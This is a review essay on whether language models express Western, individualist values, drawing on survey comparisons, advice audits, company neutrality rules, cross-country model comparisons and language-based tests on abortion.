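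Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings of the question. This count can make the answers look less stable than they were, because it includes any change, even from 8 to 7. The standard deviation was 1.23 points on the ten-point scale, which is enough to move the model past several countries in a ranking but not from one end of world opinion to the other.

The standard way to limit the effect of wording is to average over many versions of a question, and this works reasonably well for the broad pattern. Tao and colleagues saw no systematic effect from any of their ten wordings. Johnson found that PaLM's reply about the importance of religion changed depending on whether the question said "important" or "unimportant". Johnson then scored answers over sets of paraphrases and corrected for the model's preference for certain answer labels. In Nguyen and Ahmad's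 panel, the friendly and combative tones on average pushed models further in the direction they already leaned, towards self-expression and secular-rational values.

Didenko and colleagues designed their benchmark, GYROval, to be stable under such changes. It gives models short scenarios with two defensible courses of action, one for each end of an Inglehart-Welzel scale, and counts how often a model chooses each end. The researchers tested 20 models in different roles and on different topics, and also tested 11 of them in Russian and at a second randomness setting. Absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the order of the models stayed much the same.

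Nguyen and Ahmad concluded that models are hard to tell apart, but they looked at single questions. GYROval pools many scenarios, which cancels out much of the noise and makes its ranking of models more stable. Such a ranking can show that one model is reliably more secular than another, but not whether either is closer to Sweden or to Egypt, because an absolute score that shifts by a fifth of the scale can't be meaningfully compared with a national average. Trhlik and colleagues similarly found that models' broad orderings of outcomes stayed the same when the task changed, but finer rankings did not, and the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.5.

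The lean towards self-expression values has therefore persisted across new models, different developers and dozens of wordings, as has the greater distance from countries such as Jordan, Pakistan and Ethiopia. There is much weaker support for claims that a model is closest to Finland, or that its answers on abortion are more liberal than those of Americans. Most of the tests used English, so it is somewhat uncertain how far even the broad pattern extends beyond English. On homosexuality, several models' answers are clearly more permissive than those of any national public, at least when researchers make the models choose a number.

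### Resemblance and its possible causes

These findings don't show what caused the lean. Atari and colleagues attribute GPT's answers mostly to training text written by people in WEIRD societies, an explanation they call "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". That is plausible, but they studied finished models and had no version trained on different text for comparison. Labellers with the same outlook, or company rules that favour tolerance, could have produced the same answers.

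Tao and colleagues list several possible sources of the models' cultural skew, including English prompts, the training text and the values of an American development team. They also speculate that human feedback made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular than GPT-3. But the two models differ in other ways, and OpenAI has published little about how it trained its later models, so comparing them can't show whether feedback caused the change. Durmus and colleagues compared versions of their own model with different amounts of preference tuning and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. This is some evidence against labellers being the main source of the skew, at least for that model, although all the versions learned from the same mostly North American pool of labellers.

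Nguyen and Ahmad go further and argue that the Western lean comes less from training text than from how researchers have used the survey. They point out that models made for Chinese or Arabic speakers were not closer to those populations on the map. But AceGPT, the Arabic model they tested, refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and they asked every question in English, even of models built for other languages. A model could learn a great deal from Arabic text and still answer an English questionnaire in the way it has most often seen in English.

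## Studies of ordinary requests: advice on marriage, parents and abortion

People who want a chatbot's advice on their marriage usually describe the marriage and ask what to do. Even a reply that states no opinion can lean towards one society's values through the considerations it raises first and the person it treats as entitled to decide. Evidence from such replies is closer to what users see than a questionnaire score, but there is less of it, and the lean is harder to measure.

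### The April 2026 advice audit

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. Each dilemma ended with "What should I do?" For nine of the countries, each dilemma had three versions: one in the local language, one in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and one in English with that sentence. The American version was in English without such a sentence. This produced 840 answers and no refusals. The abstract gives the number of languages as seven, but the list of translations includes eight besides English.

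In one dilemma, the user and their spouse have grown apart over several years and have young children. Both families believe that divorce is wrong and would permanently damage the children. The spouse wants to stay together for the children's sake, and the user's family calls leaving selfish. In another, the user is the eldest child of ageing parents and has a chance of a much better career abroad. The younger siblings can't manage alone, and the community says the eldest has a duty to stay. The parents say they will be fine, but the user can see them struggling.

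Jeripity Venkata intended the dilemmas to be balanced. The second roughly is, but in the first almost every reason for staying comes from relatives, so a model that encourages the user to leave may partly be following what the user seems to want.

Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting the group first) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores. No human scored any answers. The two models' scores correlated at 0.575, which is only moderate agreement. The models were also given the user's country, which could have led them to score the same advice differently depending on the country.

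Jeripity Venkata subtracted a figure for local opinion, drawn from the World Values Survey and converted to a five-point scale, from each score. The mean gap was +0.76, so the advice was more individualist than local opinion. The gap was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Eight dilemmas had a clearly positive gap, including the unhappy marriage (+1.44) and the eldest child's dilemma. The main exception among the topics was whether to challenge a manager, on which the advice was slightly more deferential than local opinion (−0.26). Japan was the only country with a negative gap (−0.43). Jeripity Venkata concluded that the models had learned an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society.

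### Errors in the survey comparison

The paper compares eight of the ten dilemmas with the wrong survey question, so these gaps don't measure what they are supposed to. It identifies its five survey questions by number, but for four of those numbers, IHSN's list of variables and the World Values Survey's master questionnaire list a different subject from the one the paper gives.

| Number | Subject according to the audit | Actual subject | Dilemmas affected |
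|---|---|---|---|
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good | Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | Eldest child abroad; reporting a relative to the authorities |
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Defying parents over a degree; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | A woman's career after marriage |
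| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion (correct) | None |

For Q45, at least, the error goes beyond labelling, because the paper's figures for acceptance of divorce come from a question about respect for authority. IHSN's counts show that 55% of Americans think greater respect for authority would be a good thing and 12% a bad thing. Converted to a five-point scale, their average answer is 2.13, almost exactly the 2.10 that the paper gives for American acceptance of divorce. The paper also puts India higher, at 2.39, which would be very surprising if the question were really about divorce.

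The audit therefore compared advice about an unhappy marriage with people's views on authority, and advice to an eldest child with their views on male executives. The same questionnaire asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, which would have suited the eldest child's dilemma. The questionnaire's actual question about divorce would probably still show a gap in Nigeria, where the average answer in 2012 was 2.7 out of 10, according to IHSN, or about 1.7 on a five-point scale. The paper uses 1.0, so it probably overstates the gap.

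Japan's apparent exception may result from the error. In IHSN's counts, 81% of Japanese respondents call greater respect for authority a bad thing, and the paper converts this into the maximum score of 5 for accepting divorce. Advice can't score above 5, so neither marriage dilemma could have produced a positive gap in Japan. Jeripity Venkata reports that the exception remains without the three dilemmas on marriage and gender, but five of the other seven also rely on wrong questions. The advice given to Japanese users averaged about 3.7, on the individualist side of the scale.

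The paper also claims that the gap is largest for Nigeria and India, but its tables contradict this. Subtracting the local values from the scores gives about +1.2 for both Russia and China, compared with +0.8 for India.

### What the scores show on their own

The judges' scores, which don't depend on the survey, are the most useful part of the audit. Advice to users who wrote in English and named no country scored about 4.2. Adding the survey figures back to the gaps gives rough scores by topic. Advice on the unhappy marriage averaged about 3.9, close to the average for all ten dilemmas, so its unusually wide gap came from the survey figures. Advice on arranged marriage and on women's careers scored higher, at 4.2 to 4.3, and advice on challenging a manager was nearly balanced, at 3.1.

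Indian users received the least individualist advice, averaging about 3.0, the midpoint of the scale. Every other country's average was above 3.6. The study used English for Nigeria, so the version that named no country was identical to the American one. The answers to it scored 4.17 when the judges thought the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when they thought the user was American, so the supposed country made little difference to the judges here. When the user mentioned being from Nigeria, the score fell to about 3.8. The models adjusted their advice, but in most countries it remained on the individualist side.

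The error doesn't affect comparisons between models either, because the same figures were subtracted from each model's scores. Gemini's advice was more than 0.4 points less individualist than the other two models' advice. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Claude's individualist lean reflects Anthropic's training principles, which favour individual autonomy. But GPT-5.4's advice was just as individualist, and OpenAI trained it under different rules.

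DeepSeek-V3 also rated how strongly each answer stressed personal autonomy, giving an average of about 4.6 out of 5. Its average for family orientation was 2.8, just below the middle of the scale. The models apparently took the family into account but treated the decision as the user's own. This finding relies on one judge's ratings, because Llama's ratings on these scales hardly varied.

The audit had a single author and no human raters, so it supports only the modest claim that three recent models tended to give advice that two other models rated as individualist. This fits with a test of 21 models on everyday requests, which also found a secular and self-expressive lean. Ten dilemmas are too few to rank topics reliably, and no native speakers checked the translations, which came from Google Translate. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges both problems and warns that the judge models may share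 the bias they are measuring. If so, they might score individualist advice as balanced, which would make the lean look smaller than it is.

Even with the right survey questions, the comparison would be imperfect, because someone who tells a pollster that divorce is rarely justifiable might still advise an unhappily married friend to leave. It would be better to compare the models' advice with the advice that people in each country give on the same dilemmas. Human raters from those countries could also judge how individualist the models' advice seems there. The answers and code are public, so other researchers could rescore the answers without rerunning the experiment.

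### Indonesian words and unstated norms

Advice given in a user's own language can also rely on assumptions from another culture. The anthropologist Barkin (2026), in *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, describes a friend in Indonesia who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. The reply, in perfect Indonesian, advised the friend to put their own preferences first, communicate directly and consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect their boundaries. The friend felt that something was off, which Barkin attributes to the greater weight Indonesian social life gives to consensus and family harmony.

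Barkin then questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian. The clearest example concerns *malu*, a word often translated as "shame". It can also mean an awareness of one's place among other people, such as the feeling of having spoken out of turn in front of elders. All three chatbots mentioned this social meaning when Barkin asked for a definition, but they treated *malu* as a private emotion when it appeared in a scenario. One typical reply recommended self-reflection and building confidence. Answers to questions about *pendidikan* (education) similarly focused on individual development and the job market, with little about the ethical discipline that Indonesian schooling has traditionally stressed.

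Barkin's article offers qualitative evidence and gives no sample size, model versions or scoring method, so it can't show how often such replies occur. The family dispute came to Barkin's attention because the friend found the reply odd. The account of what is properly Indonesian also rests on Barkin's judgment and other scholars' work, and some Indonesians may prefer the more direct advice. The University of Puget Sound, where Barkin teaches, describes the findings as a warning about cultural imperialism, a stronger conclusion than these examples can support.

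*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, a more systematic study by Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, found a pattern similar to the one with *malu*. Models often gave English-centred responses even when writing in other languages, but gave more local ones when the prompt stated the cultural context. The models have the local knowledge but don't necessarily use it when the user leaves out the context, as people usually do when asking for advice.

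*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models pick up on less explicit signals. The researchers created 60 simulated users from six cultures, including Afghan, Nepali and Vietnamese ones. Some followed a given norm, such as deferring to elders, and others avoided it. The users' earlier conversations showed their habits without naming their culture. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered real health-forum questions on behalf of these users. GPT-5.2 then checked the answers against a list of suitable accommodations.

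GPT-5.2's answers suited users on 51.7% of the norms they avoided but only 6.5% of the norms they followed. Varadarajan and colleagues attribute this gap to a Western default. Part of it may have a simpler cause, since an answer can suit someone who avoids a custom just by not mentioning it, but usually has to add something to suit someone who follows it. Without any earlier conversation, GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% on avoided norms and 3.5% on followed norms, so most of its apparent success on avoided norms came from its default answers. The simpler cause accounts less well for the low score on followed norms, which rose to only 22.2% even when the researchers listed the user's norms outright.

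### Company rules on abortion and other disputed topics

Chatbots often decline to take a side on abortion, and their developers mostly want them to be neutral on such questions. OpenAI describes how it intends its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules of an earlier version, which told models to assume an objective point of view and present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. It also said that no topic is off limits, within certain safety rules. OpenAI says it encourages thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". A model that follows these rules should discuss abortion, including the arguments of people who think it is always wrong.

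OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society. The company says this would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", and that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

Anthropic's equivalent is a document it calls Claude's constitution. According to *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger learntechmaury, the document mostly avoids taking a stand on specific values, except to prohibit conduct that nearly everyone condemns. Anthropic wants Claude to be unbiased and even-handed, and wants people "across the political spectrum" to see it as fair. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic also hopes that people from many ethical traditions would recognise Claude's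 conduct as sensible and "culturally savvy".

Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* explains that the company uses the constitution at several stages of training, and that Claude uses it to write synthetic training examples. If the constitution framed moral questions in a culturally specific way, these examples could spread that framing without any labeller having chosen it.

In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) found that some models stayed neutral far more often than others. They took 353 opinions from tweets about abortion, feminism, atheism and climate change, attributed each one to a friend of the user, and asked the model whether it agreed, disagreed or was neutral. In English, Claude 3.5 Haiku was neutral on 93% of the opinions and GPT-4o mini on 71%. Gemini 1.5 Flash was neutral on only 27% and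 disagreed with 62%. All three were neutral less often in Arabic.

These percentages combine the four topics, so they aren't rates for abortion alone. A non-neutral answer isn't always a failure, since a model might reasonably reject a false statement about the climate. The prompt also offered "neutral" as an option, which could make models choose it more often than they would in ordinary conversation. GPT-4o classified the replies, and two people who checked 100 of them in English and Arabic agreed with it every time, so the classification is probably reliable. The main limitation is that all three models date from 2024, and the results may not hold for later models.

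### Whether neutrality removes the slant

The case for neutrality is that a chatbot can set out several positions and let users apply their own moral or religious views, without telling an Indonesian user that abortion is acceptable or an Australian user that it is wrong. For a company with customers in both countries, this seems fairer than adopting either country's majority opinion.

Critics reply that a model can frame a debate without taking a side in it. Suppose a chatbot gives arguments for and against abortion and ends by calling it a deeply personal decision. That ending implies that the decision belongs to the individual, which many of the Indonesians who consider abortion never justifiable would probably reject. A reply can also cover too narrow a range of positions. Balancing a woman's right to choose against a fetus's right to life covers the main American positions, but someone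 in Cairo might first want to know what religious law permits.

The companies' documents partly support the critics. OpenAI offers autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons for restraint, but societies rank these values differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) also says the company will not allow its models to be used to undermine human autonomy. However, it mentions this alongside manipulation and civic participation, so it doesn't show that OpenAI wants its models to treat abortion as a private choice. Lawfare published an interview about Claude's constitution that discusses whether the constitution's values are too Western.

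Defenders of neutrality can answer that every reply needs some framing. A person who asks "What should I do?" will have to act on the answer, and telling them that the choice is theirs leaves them free to follow their parents or a religious authority. If any wording would count as slanted, developers cannot use the criticism to improve the replies.

The dispute is partly testable, but the existing studies don't test it directly. Aldahlawi and colleagues recorded only whether a reply agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral, so a reply that called abortion a private matter and declined to take a side could count as neutral. The high autonomy scores in Jeripity Venkata's audit fit the critics' view better, but none of the ten dilemmas was about abortion. Researchers could test the dispute directly by showing people in several countries the same neutral reply and asking whether it presents their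 position as they would themselves.

Which topics count as disputed also matters. Abortion is an obvious example because American political parties fight over it. Whether an eldest child may leave ageing parents is not a party issue in the United States, and the three models in the audit never refused to advise on it. A chatbot could therefore stay carefully neutral on abortion while giving individualist advice about marriage and parents, even though users in Nigeria or Indonesia may be just as likely to disagree with that advice.

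## Comparisons of models built in different countries

American companies built the three chatbots in the advice audit and the GPT models that produced the best-known questionnaire results. If these models' lean reflects the society they were built in, models from China, Russia or the Gulf should answer differently. Several teams have tested this, mostly with American and Chinese models, and their results conflict. Separating political questions from moral ones resolves part of the conflict.

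### Differences that follow the developer's country

The broadest comparison is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024). They asked 19 models from eight countries to describe 3,991 political figures, in whichever of six languages each model supports. In a separate conversation, the same model read each description and rated, on a five-point scale, how favourably the writer seemed to view the person. Buyl and colleagues averaged these ratings over 61 tags for political positions. The method doesn't force a model to state an opinion. But each model rates its own text, so the ratings would miss a model's lean if it rated praise of its own government as neutral.

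A single scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for 54.7% of the variation in the ratings. The two models built for Arabic speakers, Jais and Silma, were at the conservative end. Models from Arab countries rated figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups lower than Western models did. Buyl and colleagues also compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English. The people whom the American models rated much more highly were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists.

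That last comparison changes both the language and the developer. Even the regional averages partly mix the two, because the models don't all support the same languages. Opinions about politicians are also only indirect evidence about contested moral questions. The closest tag, traditional morality, was among those that distinguished the Russian models, but the study did not cover divorce or abortion.

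In a four-page workshop paper, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) found that Western models consistently put individualistic ideas such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured relational ones such as harmony. If that difference carried over to advice, someone in an unhappy marriage might get different answers from a Western model and a Chinese one. Kan and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining followed by human feedback.

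Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, gave multiple-choice items from established psychological scales to two versions of ChatGPT (3.5 and 4) and two of ErnieBot, the chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. Each company's models largely showed the norms, values and habits of thought of the culture their training data came from. Tan and colleagues then had people work with a model on creative tasks. When the person and the model shared a cultural background, their solutions to local tasks were more useful, though no more novel. There was no such gain on global tasks. A field study replicated these results, so the differences seem large enough to affect users.

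All four versions are several generations old. Researchers also dispute whether such scales mean anything for a model. *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (2025) criticises a similar study for treating text that fits a collectivism scale as evidence of a real social orientation. A user who receives collectivist advice may not care whether the model has such an orientation, but here too the model's score may not predict its advice.

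### Chinese models that answer like Americans

The most direct evidence on moral questions points the other way. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models, 20 times each. The first used the 19 World Values Survey items on whether acts such as abortion, divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia are justifiable. The second was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements covering care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. They compared the models' answers with those of Chinese and American people, 5,165 for the survey items and 1,032 for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

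The measure amounts to a correlation between a model's ratings and a person's. A score of 1 means the model and the person condemn and excuse the same acts to the same relative degree. On the survey items, the models' scores were 0.30 higher with Americans than with Chinese people. The developer's country changed this gap by only 0.03, which implies gaps of about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones. On the moral foundations, the developer's country made no detectable difference. Prompting in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, only slightly reduced its lean towards American views.

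The question on homosexuality contributed most to the gap on the survey items. Leaving it out shrank the gap by about a tenth, while leaving out abortion or divorce shrank it by only 2% to 3%. Americans and the models rated abortion and divorce as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, but those two questions are a small part of why the models' answers resemble Americans'.

On the moral foundations questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers matched individual Americans slightly better than they matched individual Chinese people, so a model could look American on this measure without being especially so. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that all 20 models leaned further towards the American answers than the Chinese average did. On the survey items, the Chinese average matched Chinese individuals better, so the result there is clearer. Because the measure is a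 correlation, it also would not reveal a model that ranked the acts as Americans do but condemned all of them more strongly.

*Mirroring Cultural Dominance* (2025) found a similar result with models from four countries and a different part of the survey. The 45 items it used cover family, work, religion, child-rearing and gender roles, including whether adult children have a duty to care for their parents, but not abortion. Each model answered once, in its home language, in November 2024. The researchers scaled every item from 0 to 1 and measured the straight-line distance between each model's answers and the average answers in each of 56 countries and territories.

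| Model | Language | Closest country | Distance from the United States | Distance from home country (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o (United States) | English | Germany | 1.96 | 1.96 (2nd) |
| Qwen 2.5 (China) | Chinese | United States | 1.87 | 2.44 (31st) |
| YaLM (Russia) | Russian | United States | 2.06 | 2.32 (16th) |
| Jais (United Arab Emirates) | Arabic | Germany | 1.76 | No data |

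The models skipped different items, so distances in different rows are only roughly comparable. Still, Qwen was no closer to China than ChatGPT was (both were 2.44 away), despite having a Chinese developer and a Chinese questionnaire. The list included no Gulf states, and its only Arab country, Libya, was 51st for Jais.

Each model was interviewed only once, so small differences in rank mean little. Rewording also changed the meaning of some questions. Survey respondents are asked which groups they would not want as neighbours, while the models were asked whether such neighbours "bother people", and a model can answer yes to that without sharing the objection. Jais left about a dozen items unanswered, including those on homosexuality and on whether children suffer when their mother works. Conservative answers to these would have moved it away from Germany. *Mirroring Cultural Dominance* treats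 the refusals as a sign of cultural background and on that basis ranks the American model as the most liberal, followed by the Chinese, Russian and Emirati ones.

Direct comparisons of GPT with Baidu's ERNIE are also less clear-cut than Tan and colleagues' result suggests. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, ERNIE 4.5 and each company's image generator on eight tasks from cross-cultural psychology, with 100 runs per condition. The tasks included drawing landscapes, explaining a colleague's lateness and describing an ideal state of mind. Across the 18 measures listed in the paper's summary, the difference between the American and Chinese models matched the human pattern on seven, reversed it on nine and was absent on two.

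MIT Sloan, the business school, describes another study in which GPT and ERNIE both took on the cultural leanings of whichever language the researchers used. Testing each model only in its home language can therefore make an effect of language look like an effect of the developer's country.

The newest models have had little formal testing of this kind. *The Missing Sentence*, by the blogger pakesmichael, describes an informal test of five models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Five days of testing undermined almost all of the theory that Chinese AI carries Chinese collectivism. The reply that prompted the test had seemed to prove that theory by implying that a woman's wish to run her own life might be pride.

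### One model family, two results

Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how both sets of findings can be true. Its 72-billion-parameter version was among the models that answered moral questions more like Americans, and in *Mirroring Cultural Dominance* it was closer to the United States than to any other country. A smaller version behaves very differently on international conflicts.

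*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) presented models with incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft that had crossed a border, and tested which side they judged to have acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and reversed the question to cancel out position effects. Qwen's base model was close to neutral, but its assistant version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. For six of the seven developers studied, the assistant leaned more towards the home side than the base model did, though with so few developers that count could be chance (p = 0.125). Only Qwen's assistant ended up clearly favouring China.

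A model can favour its developer's country in a border dispute and still rate the acceptability of homosexuality much as Americans do. Findings about political questions don't carry over to moral ones, or vice versa, and most of the strong evidence for national differences between models concerns politics.

### Why the moral answers are so similar

Developers everywhere need enormous amounts of text, and Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the text on the internet is in English. A company in Beijing or Abu Dhabi may have little choice but to use it. The makers of Jais, an Arabic model, reported that its training material was 59% English and 29% Arabic, with the rest computer code. A model trained on about twice as much English as Arabic could easily pick up Western views.

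YaLM fits this explanation less well. Its training text was 75% Russian, yet its answers were closer to Americans' than to Russians'. A single interview isn't enough to show why, but the other quarter of the text might have been enough to shift the model, or people who write a lot online in Russian might hold more liberal views than the average Russian.

Training on other models' output could also spread one set of views. OpenAI has alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on text from GPT models, and journalists have noticed a DeepSeek model calling itself GPT-4. DeepSeek's models could have picked up GPT's views this way, as could the chat models that learned from GPT-4's judgments. Haslett and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why the original model leaned toward those views.

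Haslett and colleagues also suspect that a shared training goal contributes to the models' lean towards Americans. Developers in both countries train models to be harmless, and avoiding harm is close to what the Moral Foundations Questionnaire calls care. Americans and the models rated care above every other foundation, while Chinese participants gave it only average ratings. Without the care items, the models' lean towards Americans on that questionnaire shrank by about a third. The shared goal would explain less about the models' answers on divorce, where people disagree over what the harm is. Haslett and colleagues present all of these explanations as speculation, since even the companies that call their models open do not release their training data.

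### What governments and companies require

China has the best-known legal requirement on a model's values. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require models to uphold "core socialist values" and not to challenge state authority, according to Zhang (2025), in *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*. Zhang asked three Chinese chatbots (DeepSeek, Doubao and Ernie) and two American ones (ChatGPT and Claude) the same questions about political dissent, territorial disputes, censorship and relations with the United States. Asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, all the Chinese chatbots refused to answer or changed the subject, while the American ones gave factual summaries. On Taiwan, Tibet and Hong Kong, the Chinese chatbots repeated the government's position.

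"Core socialist values" is a broad phrase that a regulator could stretch to cover marriage or filial duty, but there is little sign of this in the models' answers. Five models refused some of Haslett and colleagues' survey items every time, and the refused items included abortion. Two of the five were Chinese (DeepSeek-V2 and ERNIE 4.5) and three were American (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). ERNIE answered all the items once the prompt gave it a nationality, which suggests that the law did not put any of them off limits. The Chinese models were also, on average, slightly more permissive on homosexuality than the American ones. In practice, the Chinese rules seem to apply mainly to politics and to have little effect on answers about abortion and the family.

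Models built elsewhere may be more restricted on questions about private life. Jais returned an error message about "banned words" in response to the questions on homosexuality, and YaLM suggested changing the subject when asked whether homosexual couples make equally good parents. The Jais message seems to come from a filter added on top of the model. *Mirroring Cultural Dominance* suggests state control as a possible reason for YaLM's refusal, but the researchers could not tell whether law, company caution or training text was responsible in either case.

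Companies also shape models for their own reasons. The German-built Teuken was designed to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, and in French and Spanish it was an outlier at the progressive end of Buyl and colleagues' spectrum. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's was more favourable to figures associated with central planning, and Alibaba's to those associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups. The same law applies to both companies, so the law can't explain this difference. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market and Alibaba for an international one.

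### What the developer's country stands for

Models built in different countries tend to differ in several ways at once. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024), a comparison of four American and four Chinese models, defines an American model as one that an American organisation developed and trained mostly on English, and a Chinese model as one that a Chinese organisation developed and trained mostly on Chinese. The labellers, the written rules and the law usually differ as well, so if two such models give different answers about divorce, any of these differences could be the reason. Bladon and Bent narrowed the possibilities by comparing each assistant with its own base model, but they could not say which part of post-training mattered, because the developers disclose too little.

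The word "creators" in Buyl and colleagues' title also goes beyond what anyone has measured. These studies classify a model by its developer's country, which doesn't show where the people who designed its training grew up or what they think about abortion. Developers publish little about the nationality of those teams and less about their moral views, so nobody can check whether a model's answers resemble those of its makers. Nationality would be a poor guide to a model's answers in any case. When the researchers compared American models in English, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were at opposite ends of the spectrum, with Gemini's answers much more favourable to progressive figures.

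## Tests of the training text: language comparisons and added pretraining

Models from different countries differ in their training text, labellers, rules and laws, so it is hard to tell which of these causes a difference in their answers. Researchers can better isolate the effect of training text by asking one model the same question in different languages. The same labellers and written rules shaped GPT-4's answers in Swedish and Polish, but it learned each language mostly from text by native speakers. If its answers on abortion differ in the same direction as Swedish and Polish public opinion, the training text is the most likely cause. Researchers can also test the effect directly by adding text to a model's pretraining and checking whether its answers change.

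The language comparison is a natural experiment that holds other causes only roughly constant. Post-training data are mostly in English, so a company's rules may affect answers in other languages less. Consistent with this, the three chatbots that Aldahlawi and colleagues tested stayed neutral less often in Arabic than in English. A gap between English and another language could therefore come from post-training. Comparing two languages that both had little post-training avoids most of this problem. It also helps if each language is spoken mainly in one country, as Swedish and Polish are and Arabic and Spanish are not.

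### Abortion in Swedish, Polish and English

Walker and Timoneda (2024), in *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models*, chose Swedish and Polish for this reason. Public support for abortion in Sweden is among the highest in the world, while Poland has low support and one of Europe's most restrictive abortion laws. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the opening "A woman who has an abortion is" in Swedish, Polish and English, and collected 500 completions per language from each model. Two coders marked each of the 3,000 completions as pro-abortion or not. They counted "in charge of her own body" as pro-abortion, but not "guilty of murder" or neutral completions, such as one about how often these women visit a doctor.

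| Language | Pro-abortion, GPT-3.5 | Pro-abortion, GPT-4 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 43.4% | 56.6% | +13.2 |
| English | 49% | 95.9% | +47 |
| Swedish | 53.4% | 67.0% | +13.6 |

Swedish completions were about ten points more liberal than Polish ones in both models. With 500 answers in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of that size. Descriptions of the woman as a murderer, a criminal or a monster were more common in the Polish completions.

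Walker and Timoneda use these figures to separate the effect of the training text from the effect of what OpenAI did afterwards, which they call filtering. Their reasoning amounts to treating the share of liberal answers in language $l$ from model $m$ as a sum of two effects:

$$s_{l,m} = t_l + f_m,$$

where $t_l$ is the effect of the text in that language and $f_m$ the effect of filtering in that model. Subtracting the Polish share from the Swedish one within a single model cancels the filtering and leaves the text. Subtracting GPT-3.5's share from GPT-4's within a single language cancels the text and leaves the filtering. The Swedish and Polish figures fit this well, since the gap between them barely changes from one model to the next.

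English does not fit, because it rose by 47 points, so whatever changed between the two models had a much larger effect in English. Walker and Timoneda attribute this to OpenAI concentrating its filtering on English, which is plausible. But the second subtraction also requires the training text to have stayed the same, and it didn't. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on newer text, some of it licensed, and has not fully disclosed what that text was. GPT-3.5 isn't an unfiltered baseline either, because OpenAI developed it from InstructGPT. Walker and Timoneda therefore cannot show with this design that the rise "can only be attributed to OpenAI's filtering methods", as they claim, though a jump of 47 points in one language makes it likely that later training played some role.

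The gap between Swedish and Polish is better evidence, but it depends on one prompt per language, and the prompts are not exact translations. The Polish prompt puts the abortion in the past, and the Swedish one ends with an extra word, *det* ("it"). Small changes in wording can greatly change models' answers, so the phrasing could account for some of the ten points. A second test makes it harder to attribute all the differences between languages to phrasing. When Walker and Timoneda asked about Catalan independence, GPT-3.5 gave a negative completion 61% of the time in Spanish and 31% in Catalan, and GPT-4 did so 39% of the time in Spanish and 8.5% in Catalan.

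Even at face value, these results leave much of GPT-4's default answer unexplained. Americans are less accepting of abortion than Swedes, yet GPT-4's English completions were far more liberal than its Swedish ones. If the training text alone determined the answer, the Swedish completions should have been more liberal, as they were in GPT-3.5.

### Local languages without local values

If a model learns speakers' moral views along with their language, its answers in different languages should reproduce many of the differences between countries. Vicario and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini how justifiable 13 acts are. They used each country's own survey questionnaires and ran every item ten times per language. For countries surveyed in several languages, they weighted the answers by each language's share of interviews. Nigeria's score, for instance, is 55% English, 28% Hausa and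 the rest Yoruba and Igbo.

The model's answers varied with language, but not in a way that preserved the differences between countries. In every language, its answers on abortion, divorce, homosexuality, euthanasia and casual sex clustered around values typical of WEIRD countries. It condemned bribery and cheating on taxes almost everywhere, and more harshly than the public does. On political violence, its answers varied more from country to country than public opinion does.

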